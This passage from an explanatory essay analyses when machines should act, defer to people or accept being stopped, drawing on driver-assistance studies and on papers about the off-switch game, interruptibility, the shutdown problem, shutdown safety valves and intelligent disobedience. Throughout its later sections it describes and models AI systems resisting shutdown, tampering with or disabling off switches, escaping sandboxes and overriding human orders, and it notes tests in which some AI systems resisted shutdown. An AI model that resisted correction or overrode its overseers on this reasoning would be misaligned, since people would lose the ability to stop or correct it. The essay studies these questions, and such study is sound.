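| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Yes, by objecting in time |
| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do and does it | No |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | No |
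| 8–9 | Acts, then reports only if the person asks (8) or if it decides to (9) | No |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No |

A system that acts without asking may still let a person take back control, as Auto-GCAS does. The scale describes only how an action begins, so permanent human authority may be compatible with level 6 and above, even though a strict reading would seem to rule those levels out.

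### A driver who has not braked

In Inagaki and Sheridan's first example, a driver is following a car that may brake sharply. The situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either braking (A, for action) or not (NA). A computer monitors the road and the driver, and can be wrong about either. Quotation marks show the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it reports danger when the situation is unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it reports danger when the situation is safe.

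The computer checks the road first and does nothing if it classifies the road as safe. Otherwise it checks the driver, and intervenes only if it detects no braking. The designers can make it either sound a warning or apply the brakes.

Suppose the danger is real and the driver is not braking. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the chances of preventing an accident are:

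- with a warning, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds | warning)
- with automatic braking, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The second figure can never be lower than the first, because it leaves out a factor that is at most 1. This is almost true by definition, since a machine that brakes by itself doesn't need anyone to hear it. The model assumes that the brakes always work and prevent the accident, which they may not do on ice.

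On a safe road with a driver who isn't braking, both designs have the same probability of intervening by mistake, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning annoys the driver and makes them trust the system less, but needless braking may cause the car behind to run into this one. The computer might also fail to notice that a driver is already braking. This error matters less, because a car can easily detect when its brakes are in use, and the driver would only feel the car brake a little harder than expected.

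Inagaki and Sheridan don't weigh these errors against each other, but their model implies a condition for doing so. Let *p* be the proportion of occasions that are dangerous, *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning, *C* the harm from an accident, and *K* the extra harm from braking needlessly instead of warning needlessly. Automatic braking is safer overall when

*p* × P("U"|U) × (1 − *r*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × P("U"|S) × *K*

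The left side is the harm that warnings would fail to prevent, and the right side is the harm from braking for no reason. The term for noticing that the driver isn't braking appears on both sides and cancels out.

As an invented example, suppose drivers are not braking on 100,000 occasions, 100 of which are dangerous. The computer recognises 95 of the dangers and always notices that the driver isn't braking. If drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings, warnings prevent about 67 accidents and automatic braking prevents 95. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the car also brakes needlessly 999 times. If one in 50 of those stops leads to a collision from behind, automatic braking causes about 20 crashes, and its net advantage over warnings falls to about nine accidents.

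The next table varies the false-alarm rate and the drivers' response rate. It treats all crashes as equally bad and false warnings as harmless.

| False-alarm rate | Drivers respond to 40% of warnings | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Braking has 55 fewer crashes | 27 fewer | 3 fewer |
| 1% | 37 fewer | 9 fewer | 15 more |
| 2% | 17 fewer | 11 more | 35 more |

If drivers respond to 70 per cent of warnings, automatic braking is safer only while the false-alarm rate is below about 1.4 per cent. That threshold falls to about 0.24 per cent if they respond to 95 per cent. The lower rows of the right-hand column are unrealistic, however, because at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent drivers would hear more than ten false warnings for every real one, and few would keep responding to nearly all of them.

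Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect more information before it responds. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delay is a particular problem for warnings, because it leaves the driver less time to react. A car that brakes by itself can wait longer, just as Auto-GCAS waits until the last instant to pull the aircraft up.

Inagaki also describes computer simulations of drivers using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The simulated drivers became less vigilant after the system had worked well for a while. When the car ahead then braked hard, significantly more accidents happened if the system only gave an alert than if it also braked, either at once or after the driver failed to respond.

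### An engine failure at take-off

As an aircraft accelerates for take-off, who is best placed to hold authority can change within seconds. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1, which is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the remaining runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue the take-off if it fails at V1 or above.

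The difficulty is that the pilot must have started stopping by V1, not just decided to. Inagaki's chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999) models what happens when an engine-failure warning appears that may be false. The pilot may believe the warning, disbelieve it or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates then follows either a trustful policy, assuming that the engine has failed, or a distrustful one, assuming that it is working.

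Different mistakes have different consequences. The crew might abandon a take-off needlessly, run off the end of the runway, or take off when they should have stopped and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. Inagaki compares a pilot's expected loss under each policy with that of an automated system that makes the decision itself.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains four knots every second. The pilot takes two seconds to begin stopping the aircraft, or four if hesitating, and the computer takes a quarter of a second. Inagaki's four phases are then as follows.

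| Speed when the warning appears | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 124 knots | The computer, and the pilot even after hesitating | The pilot |
| 124–132 knots | The computer, and the pilot if there is no hesitation | It depends on the probabilities and costs |
| 132–139 knots | Only the computer | It depends on the probabilities and costs |
| 139–140 knots | Neither | The computer |

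Early in the run, the pilot has time to recognise a false warning. In the last phase, a pilot who sees "engine failure" just below V1 may follow the normal rule and begin to stop. Two seconds later the aircraft is travelling at about 147 knots and may not have enough runway left. Inagaki's computer would continue the take-off. It never stops the aircraft in this phase, because no pilot would accept a machine that braked while the pilot was trying to take off.

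In the model, the computer is therefore clearly better only for a very short period, a quarter of a second with these figures. In the two middle phases, the answer depends on how often the warning is false and how serious each mistake is. The only general result for those phases is that the distrustful policy does at least as well as the trustful one, so a pilot who is still unsure should lean towards taking off.

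Even the computer's clear advantage depends on the wording of the warning. "Engine failure" means stop at one speed and go at another, and the pilot has to work out which. If the display shows "Go", the pilot does as well as the computer in the last phase of the model. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective than an "Engine Failure" caution. Middleton, Srivatsan and Person (1994) describe a NASA take-off display that also gives explicit go or no-go advice. The agency evaluated the display in a Boeing 737 simulator.

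Better messages strengthen the case for leaving the pilot in charge, but they can go out of date. An "Abort" message that appears at 131 knots is good advice if the pilot acts at once, but bad advice if the pilot hesitates for two seconds. Inagaki also reports an experiment in a two-engine aircraft simulator. It compared full human authority with a system in which the computer could take over and continue the take-off if it calculated that people could no longer begin stopping by V1. Some runs under full human authority ended in overruns even with the improved messages, while none did when the computer could take over. Inagaki's account doesn't give the number of participants or overruns, so it's hard to tell how much difference the computer made.

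The chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua describes another experiment in more detail. In it, 30 students ran a simulated heating plant and dealt with leaking and broken pipes. The warnings were right 100, 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Each student worked both with full control and with a computer that could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. The students had far more accidents when they had full control. But people were better at avoiding needless shutdowns, and they dealt with small faults more efficiently, especially when the warnings were reliable. In severe faults, the computer was better at limiting the loss of water, however reliable the warnings were. These results support dividing authority by the severity of the fault more than giving the computer authority over everything.

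### Protection that a driver can overpower

Braking for a driver who has failed to brake is easier to justify than blocking something the driver is trying to do. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, treats these as two kinds of authority and regards only the second as seriously controversial.

Inagaki and Sheridan's example of the second kind is a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car comes up from behind. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. The calculation resembles the one for braking. If the computer correctly detects both the lane change and the danger, hard protection prevents the collision, whereas soft protection prevents it only if the driver feels the resistance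 and abandons the lane change.

The computer is more likely to be wrong here than in the braking example. It has to infer what the driver is about to do, for instance from how often the driver glances at the side mirror. If it wrongly classifies the next lane as unsafe, soft protection makes a safe lane change harder, and hard protection prevents it.

That could be disastrous if the driver was changing lanes to escape danger. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, an article on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) imagines a full petrol tanker braking suddenly just ahead, too close for the driver to avoid it by braking. The driver might reasonably swerve and risk hitting a car in the next lane.

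Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, tested something similar with 48 drivers in a simulator, split into two equal groups. For one group, the wheel became much harder to turn when a lane change was dangerous, but drivers could overpower it. For the other, the car steered itself and turning the wheel had no effect. Each driver faced two hazards that the systems could handle and two beyond their design, which made 48 events of each type per group.

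When the hazard was a car in the blind spot, which both systems could detect, drivers had seven collisions with soft protection and three with hard protection. The result was reversed for hazards beyond the systems' design, with 32 collisions under soft protection and 40 under hard protection. Drivers ran into the car in front nine times with soft protection and 20 times with hard protection. In one of these hazards, the system stopped a lane change because of a motorcycle in the blind spot, and then the car in front stopped suddenly. The system could not detect this second danger, and the driver could hardly avoid it without steering.

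Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the same experiment and two later ones. For the second experiment, they improved the systems to detect vehicles in a wider area around the car. They also added an adaptive system, which stiffened the wheel when the driver could see the other vehicle and took over the steering only when that vehicle was in the blind spot. Forty new drivers, in four groups of ten, each faced four hazards.

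| Type of help | Collisions in 40 events |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft protection | 10 |
| Adaptive system | 5 |
| Hard protection | 0 |

The adaptive system, which shifted authority, did worse than hard protection, which always took over, and this weakens the case for shifting authority. However, drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more, which matters if they can switch off a system they dislike. The simulator also favoured taking over, because drivers could not see into the blind spot, whereas a driver on a real road can turn to look.

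Together, the two experiments suggest that hard protection is safest when its sensors cover every hazard nearby, but can be worse than soft protection when they don't. A designer who cannot be sure of the sensors has a good reason to let drivers overpower the system, although some will do so when the system is right. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, also found that a driver's mistaken reasoning could make soft protection less effective.

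### When a transfer surprises people

Critics object that people cannot work well with a machine if they don't know when it will take over. Drivers seem to share this concern. In simulator tests described in *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), drivers accepted a system that acted on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Sheridan add that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection against lane changes, although this protection prevented more accidents than warnings did.

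One remedy is to announce each transfer. Inagaki and colleagues proposed level 6.5 for emergencies in which there is no time for a veto but an unexplained action would confuse people. Announcements also matter when a computer returns control to a person. Inagaki imagines a car that has been steering itself and now needs to hand the steering back to an idle driver. At level 5, the computer asks whether the driver would like to steer, and keeps steering if there is no answer. At level 6, it says that it will hand over in a few seconds unless the driver objects. At level 7, it hands over and then tells the driver. At level 8 or above, it may say nothing, leaving the driver to find out when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

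If the driver has fallen asleep, though, a computer that announces a handover at level 6 still leaves nobody steering. A driver's failure to respond may justify taking control, but before giving it up, the computer needs evidence that somebody has taken over, such as a firm grip on the wheel.

Announcements don't remove all the confusion either. In Alzamili's experiment, the car with hard protection sounded a tone before it took over, another when the danger had passed, and a third when the driver could steer again. Its drivers were still slower to brake than those with soft protection, who felt resistance in the wheel but could steer normally.

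Practice may help. In Muslim and Itoh's third experiment, 42 drivers each did four weekly sessions. In the first session, without help, they had 77 collisions in 168 events. With the adaptive system, they had 26 in the second session, eight in the third and none in the fourth, after training in how to use it. But there was no comparison group and the drivers faced the same types of hazard repeatedly, so they may just have learnt to expect a car in the blind spot.

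Haptic shared control avoids sudden transfers of control by having the driver and the automation steer together. A motor applies force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and go along with it or resist. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* likens this to riding a horse, which follows the rider's directions but can also see danger.

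The evidence is mixed. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two approaches. De Winter had earlier argued that shared control performs only slightly better than driving by hand. Abbink replies that its purpose is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's mistakes. The three agree that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. In an emergency, shared control has the same weakness as soft protection, since a driver who is strong enough to correct the machine can also override it when it is right.

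### Who answers for the machine's decision

Shifting authority also makes it less clear who is responsible for an accident. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, acknowledges that machine-initiated control does not fully fit the Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan reply that it may be unwise to blame people who had no time to act just because they formally had full authority.

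Japanese regulators also worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car dealt with every emergency. Manufacturers therefore designed early automatic braking systems to make collisions less severe, not to prevent them. Inagaki argued in 2011 that this fear was probably exaggerated for emergency braking. The braking lasts only a few seconds, so a driver who relied on it would risk death and gain no useful free time. By 2022, de Winter and colleagues could define emergency braking as a system that brings the car to a full stop.

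People can nevertheless come to rely on a safety system without deciding to. In an experiment by Inagaki, 20 students used cruise control that alerted them when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to sound in the next one, and the students reacted significantly more slowly. Real drivers face such emergencies much less often, so they have less chance to form the habit of relying on an alert. But the system in the experiment left the emergency braking to the students, so keeping the driver in charge would not by itself prevent this reliance.

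Billings's principle that authority and responsibility belong together offers a way to divide blame. If a car takes over the brakes for two seconds, the company that decided when it would do so should be responsible for what happens in those two seconds, including any needless stop. Blame is harder to assign with soft protection, because the driver and the motor may have been pushing the wheel in opposite directions when the car crashed. Investigators would need a record of both forces to tell whether the driver resisted a correct intervention or failed to overcome a wrong one.

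## The case for a machine that decides when to defer

Inagaki and Sheridan expect designers to decide in advance when a machine may take over from a person. Some theorists would rather have the machine work this out each time, by comparing the likely results of acting alone and of letting a person decide. Most of these theorists' work is mathematics about simplified machines that rank outcomes and choose the highest-ranked one. Such a machine "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it chooses accordingly.

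### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit one person, but which is unsure how. It is considering an action with an unknown value, U, which is positive if the action helps the person and negative if it does harm. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

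Suppose that after the gas alarm, the warehouse robot is about to push a loaded trolley out of a corridor. There is a 90 per cent chance that this will clear an escape route, worth +10, and a 10 per cent chance that it will hit somebody behind the trolley, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits for a person who can see behind the trolley and makes no mistakes, the trolley moves only when the way is clear, and the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

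In general, deferring to an error-free person is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. The best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worth less, because the person chooses the better outcome in each case, while the robot must make one choice for all of them. Here the difference is 2, because deferring avoids a 10 per cent chance of losing 20.

The robot has an incentive to keep its switch because it is uncertain how much the action is worth. If it were certain that the action was worth 7, the person could tell it nothing useful, and even a small chance of a needless stop would make deferring worse than acting. Asimov's robot Cutie, for example, had no doubts and locked its engineers out.

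The incentive also requires the person's decision to depend on U. A power cut is equally likely to stop the trolley whether or not the way is clear, so a robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to one. A person who can see the corridor is more likely to stop the trolley when somebody is behind it.

### When the person panics or cannot answer

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever choice is right. Deferring is then worth 9 − 11*e*, and acting alone is better when *e* is above about 0.18.

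Needless stops account for 9*e* of that loss, and missed dangers for only 2*e*. If a person misses every danger but never stops the trolley needlessly, the outcome is no worse than if the robot had acted alone, since it would have hit the same people anyway. So in this example, a person who panics and hits the switch does more damage than one who freezes, provided the robot treats silence as permission to continue.

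If the machine treats silence as an order to stop, deferring helps only when somebody is there to answer. If the probability of reaching an error-free person is *r*, deferring is worth 9*r*. Acting alone is worth 7, so deferring is better only if *r* is above about 0.78. The next table combines the two problems, with the value of acting alone still 7.

| Chance of reaching the person | No errors | 10% errors | 30% errors |
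|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Asking for permission is worthwhile in only three of the nine cases. If the staff are in a shelter room with poor reception, a robot that waits for an answer will mostly stand still and leave the trolley in the way.

The robot could instead go ahead if nobody answers, as at level 6 of Inagaki's scale. If waiting loses no value, deferring to an error-free person is then worth 7 + 2*r*, which is never less than the value of acting at once. But if the delay would reduce the value by more than 2, the robot should act immediately, even when the person always answers correctly.

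These conclusions could change as soon as the alarm sounds. If people are leaving through the corridor, the chance that somebody is behind the trolley might rise to 40 per cent. Acting is then worth −2, so a robot should switch off if it has nobody to consult or gets no answer. Deferring to a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 0.43. The panicked person who is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and was not worth consulting before, now is. A robot with no connection to the alarm would still be using the old figures.

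The larger risk is that the robot misjudges the person. Suppose it estimates *e* at 0.3 when the true figure is 0.05. It will act alone and get 7, when deferring would have been worth 8.45. If it has disabled its switch, the person can't correct this mistake either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a good example of when a machine should not defer. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly. The case for overriding a toddler is stronger than the case for overriding a frightened adult, who may have seen something the machine has missed.

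### What the off-switch game leaves out

To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That is reasonable for someone choosing between two routes to work, but people under pressure may make more mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. That choice depends on only five statistics, which a designer would still have to estimate for a real emergency.

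Someone who appears to make a mistake may instead be unable to rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that machines should allow for this. For example, a safety officer might have no settled view on whether to save the medical stores or the only backup generator. If the robot forces a choice, the officer may pick the stores in one drill and the generator in the next. A robot that expects a complete ranking will treat the change as a mistake, and so have less reason to defer to the officer in future.

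The person and the robot may also believe different things about the situation. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the guarantees in both their paper and the original game. If the robot's sensors show a clear corridor and the person has just heard a cry from behind the trolley, they may want the same outcome but disagree about whether the robot should move. The robot might then attribute the person's stop order to panic.

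The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable its switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. A warehouse robot with access to the security cameras, for example, would have such a source.

Designers cannot solve these problems by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Any further uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

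### Learning as if nobody will press the button again

A robot that learns from experience may come to avoid being stopped even if nobody intended it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a hypothetical robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, its owner shuts it down and carries it inside just to keep it dry. This lowers the average reward for carrying to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, even though the owner wanted the outside boxes more.

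Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for learning software, describes the aim as building agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". In one test, the software can get the most reward by stepping on a button that disables the interruption, but a safe system should leave that button alone.

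The first part of the solution is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When it rains, a signal makes the robot go back inside, as if it had chosen to. The second part is to use a learning method that does not count this forced return against going outside.

Some methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the best available action will follow. The robot could have carried a box after going outside, so going outside keeps its high value even when the robot is forced to return. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so every forced return lowers its estimate of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

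The proof for these two methods assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other. The robot must also keep trying every action in every situation. It can't learn the value of an action that people always stop, so it must sometimes ignore the stop signal while it is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it could still ignore one signal in a hundred after visiting a situation 10,000 times, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not near a person's hand.

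The guarantee fails without suitable learning rules. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions unsolved. If a robot has advance notice of a 2 a.m. shutdown, its owner would want it to put down whatever it is carrying first, but a robot that ignores future interruptions has no reason to do so.

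This approach also discards the information that makes deferring worthwhile in the off-switch game. If people repeatedly stop a robot near a leaking pipe, the robot might learn from the stops to avoid the pipe. But if it learns as if the stops will never recur, it will keep going back unless its designers give it another way to detect the leak.

### Why a useful machine might interfere with its button

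In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether a machine can shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do its job competently. Three theorems in the paper suggest that this is harder than it sounds.

The first shows that, under certain conditions, a machine that ranks staying on above shutting down will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one with the opposite ranking will try to cause it to be pressed. Suppose a machine values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press it, so the average result is 8.2. If interfering cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the average rises to 9.4, so the machine interferes even though it has no special drive to survive.

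The second theorem shows why it is difficult for designers to avoid this by making the machine indifferent to shutdown. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a short run to three in a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the machine has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. Each of those preferences could give it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

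According to the third theorem, the more patient a machine is, the more it will sacrifice to control its shutdown button. A useful machine should generally give up discovering 50 facts now in order to discover 101 in the next period. But if someone is about to shut it down, a machine that patient would also give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover the 101.

The theorems are useful to engineers because a machine can avoid their conclusions only by failing to meet one of their conditions. Thornley considers the main conditions in turn.

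| Condition that the machine would break | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It looks at least one step ahead | It would be of little use |
| It favours better chances of outcomes it prefers | It could not act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Its preferences are consistent: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C | No obvious help with shutdown |
| It ranks two options the same way whatever else is available | Some promise, but earlier designs had flaws |
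| It treats tampering with the button as neutral in itself | An aversion to tampering might be too narrow or too weak |
| It can rank any two outcomes | Possibly no reason to affect the button |
| It is patient | Less interference, but less useful work |

The most natural way to stop a machine from tampering with its shutdown button is to train it to dislike tampering. Engineers could punish it each time it blocked somebody's path to the button. But it might learn only not to block people, and still build a decoy button or talk them out of pressing the real one. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether a machine has learned to avoid tampering in general.

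Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's machine decides what to do before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement but still drop it when told to. Similarly, a machine that would rather keep working may prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. A machine that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them. Tests suggest that some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions can reduce or remove the resistance.

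Thorstad's reply is persuasive for a machine that already gives enough weight to what people want. It doesn't help with one that gives their wishes little weight, or one that has concluded that the person asking is confused. The latter may treat the request as evidence but give it little weight, as the trolley robot would with a person who errs too often. Thorstad also focuses mainly on catastrophes that threaten humanity's future, where it is easier to assume that an emphatic warning would change the machine's estimate.

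Thorstad has a separate objection to machines that cannot rank all outcomes. A team led by Carissa Cullen trained simple software to collect coins without favouring longer or shorter runs. Given a choice, the software picks the length of its run more or less at random, then collects as many coins as it can in that time. This removes the incentive to put off shutdown, but the software may then stop even when there is good reason to continue. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, it averages about 50 coins when it could collect 100 every time. In an emergency, such a machine might not resist the stop button, but it might end a rescue early for no reason.

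### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose the simpler rule that obeying a stop command should come before everything else. They show why designers can't achieve this just by giving the machine a large bonus for obedience. Suppose each box delivered is worth 1 and obeying a stop command is worth 100. A robot with 150 boxes left would score higher by ignoring the command. A larger bonus doesn't solve the problem, because a long enough list of boxes would still outweigh it.

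An infinite bonus for obeying doesn't work either. Obeying and doing a good job would be worth infinity plus 5, and obeying and doing a bad job would be worth infinity plus 3. Those values are equal, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the good job and would be useless.

The proposed solution is to compare options in two stages, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. The robot first checks whether each option complies with the command, and compares the value of the work only when two options tie. No number of boxes can outweigh a stop command, but the robot can still choose between good and bad ways of working.

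The scheme requires that the value of obeying not depend on the task. That suits the warehouse robot, which can stand still whatever it was doing, but not a reactor's cooling pumps, because the harm from stopping them depends on how hot the fuel is. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this and say that the surrounding equipment must be able to bring the system to a safe state. An autopilot can obey an order to switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Without such support, a machine that always obeys an order to stop could cause an accident.

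The machine must also detect whether somebody has ordered it to stop. If it learns from a record of people's preferences that omits this information, it will learn only what people wanted most often. A machine that people usually wanted running will then block the rare order to stop, while one they usually wanted off may shut down when they need it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore prefer to build the priority into the machine and let it learn only about the work. How to do this in practice remains an open question.

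Finally, their model assumes that the stop command is simple enough for people to give correctly, even if they make mistakes about everything else. A panicked person may get even that command wrong. In the original trolley example, a robot that acts alone gets 7, while one that announces its plan and always obeys a person who is wrong 30 per cent of the time gets 5.7. Where standing still is safe, it seems reasonable to give up that 1.3 so that nobody has to rely on the robot's own estimate of how often the person is wrong.

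The same strictness would be harder to justify for other rules. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute ban on killing might refuse to drive at all, because every journey risks a fatal accident. Asimov's Three Laws have this problem, since they rank vague duties in a strict order. The rule "stop when told" is much clearer, and people can plan for its consequences.

### A machine whose main goal is to be switched off

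*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the unusual idea of giving an AI system the main goal of being switched off, with useful work as its second-best option. Developers would make switching off difficult, so that a system of ordinary ability would do the work instead. A system that became dangerously capable would find a way to switch itself off, just as excess pressure opens a safety valve.

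The design places one sandbox, a restricted computing environment, inside another. The AI system works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a limited channel. A simple off switch lies outside the inner sandbox but within the outer one, which is as hard to escape as possible. Developers deliberately leave ways out of the inner sandbox that require the abilities they fear. For example, they could set up a website that shuts the system down when anybody visits it, and tell the system the address. If the system ever gained unrestricted access to the web, its best move would be to visit that page.

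This makes Thornley's first theorem useful to the designers, because the machine tries to cause its own shutdown. It also differs from an ordinary tripwire, which a capable system might try to avoid.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system in this way:

- Every dangerous ability has a weaker version that is enough to reach the switch. If the developers overlook an ability, a system that has it could do harm without ever getting out of the inner sandbox.
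- Abilities grow in small enough steps for developers to test a system that can reach the switch but is not yet dangerous. After a sudden jump, the first system able to reach the switch might already be able to escape altogether.
- A system that can reach the switch uses it immediately. One with earlier training to finish every task might complete its work first, and make major changes to the world along the way.
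- The developers stop building stronger systems once one has switched itself off. If they simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, they defeat the purpose of the valve.

The last assumption is about people, and commercial pressure makes it doubtful. A company whose new product keeps switching itself off has a reason to make the switch harder to reach.

The goal can also cause harm if developers specify it badly. A system might create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or shut down in a destructive way. Developers would therefore have to specify that it should switch off quickly, using the switch, with as little effect on anything else as possible. Conitzer admits that this is hard to define precisely.

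People might also come to depend on a system that has never managed to switch itself off, until one day it succeeds. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves, so that it is unlikely to succeed after years of service. But a change in the outside world could still let the system switch itself off. For instance, an evacuation might leave a terminal unlocked, and a system controlling a hospital's ventilation would then stop when patients most needed it. The proposal is better suited to testing new AI systems than to running protective equipment. Conitzer presents it as one tool among several, and Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on machines that resist being stopped but have not found a robust solution.

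### Guide dogs that refuse an order

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that a good artificial teammate sometimes has to disobey, as a guide dog does. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog refuses to move. Trainers teach dogs to do this because the handler wants to cross the road safely and gave the order without knowing about the car.

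Mirsky describes five steps by which a machine could do the same. It keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out what the handler wants at the moment. It then infers the handler's plan for achieving this and checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it can ask a question, suggest another plan or, if necessary, override the order. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage. It could suggest another route before they set off, which is much better than refusing at the kerb.

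This is a serious challenge to the idea that more obedience always makes a machine safer. In the off-switch game, the person knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. With a guide dog, it is often the other way round. Suppose a person ordering the trolley forward overlooks somebody behind it one time in ten. If the robot independently overlooks that person just as often, and either of them can prevent the move, the trolley hits somebody on only one such occasion in a hundred. But there will also be more needless stops. If each of them independently halts one safe move in ten, the trolley will fail to make 19 per cent of safe moves.

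A machine can refuse an order to go and still give absolute priority to an order to stop. A guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb does not prevent its handler from standing still. If the dog is wrong, they lose a little time, and the handler can question the decision or ask somebody for help.

Mirsky's scale of disobedience goes further. A guide dog may pull its handler away from an obstacle, briefly taking control of where they go. A driverless car might break the speed limit for a passenger in a medical crisis. In a fire, a warehouse robot might break through the fence around its working area to carry explosive materials out of the building. At the highest level, a fully autonomous machine could reject its whole mission. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) has since described the general idea in terms of game theory.

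The robot that breaks the fence needs much more information than the dog does. It has to recognise a real fire, determine that the explosives are safer outside, and choose a route that avoids people. The staff may have gathered in the car park on the other side of the fence because they expected the robot to stay inside. If the alarm is false, the robot will have carried explosives towards them unnecessarily. The five steps may not help much, because there may be no time to discuss the plan and nobody at the controls.

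The site's managers could deal with most of this before any fire. They could mark a route and a place to leave the explosives, keep the assembly point well away from both, and have the fire alarm open a gate for the robot. The robot could then remove the explosives without disobeying anyone, and a person could still order it to stop.

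## When stopping is dangerous

Benavoli and colleagues propose that a stop command should come before everything else. This rule works only for a machine that can reach a safe state, which is difficult for many machines.

Perez compares three kinds of machine that people have long had to stop in emergencies. An escalator needs only a simple stop, triggered by pressing a button. A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop, in which the steps follow a fixed order. A railway needs a networked stop, because each train that halts affects the trains around it.

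### Escalators

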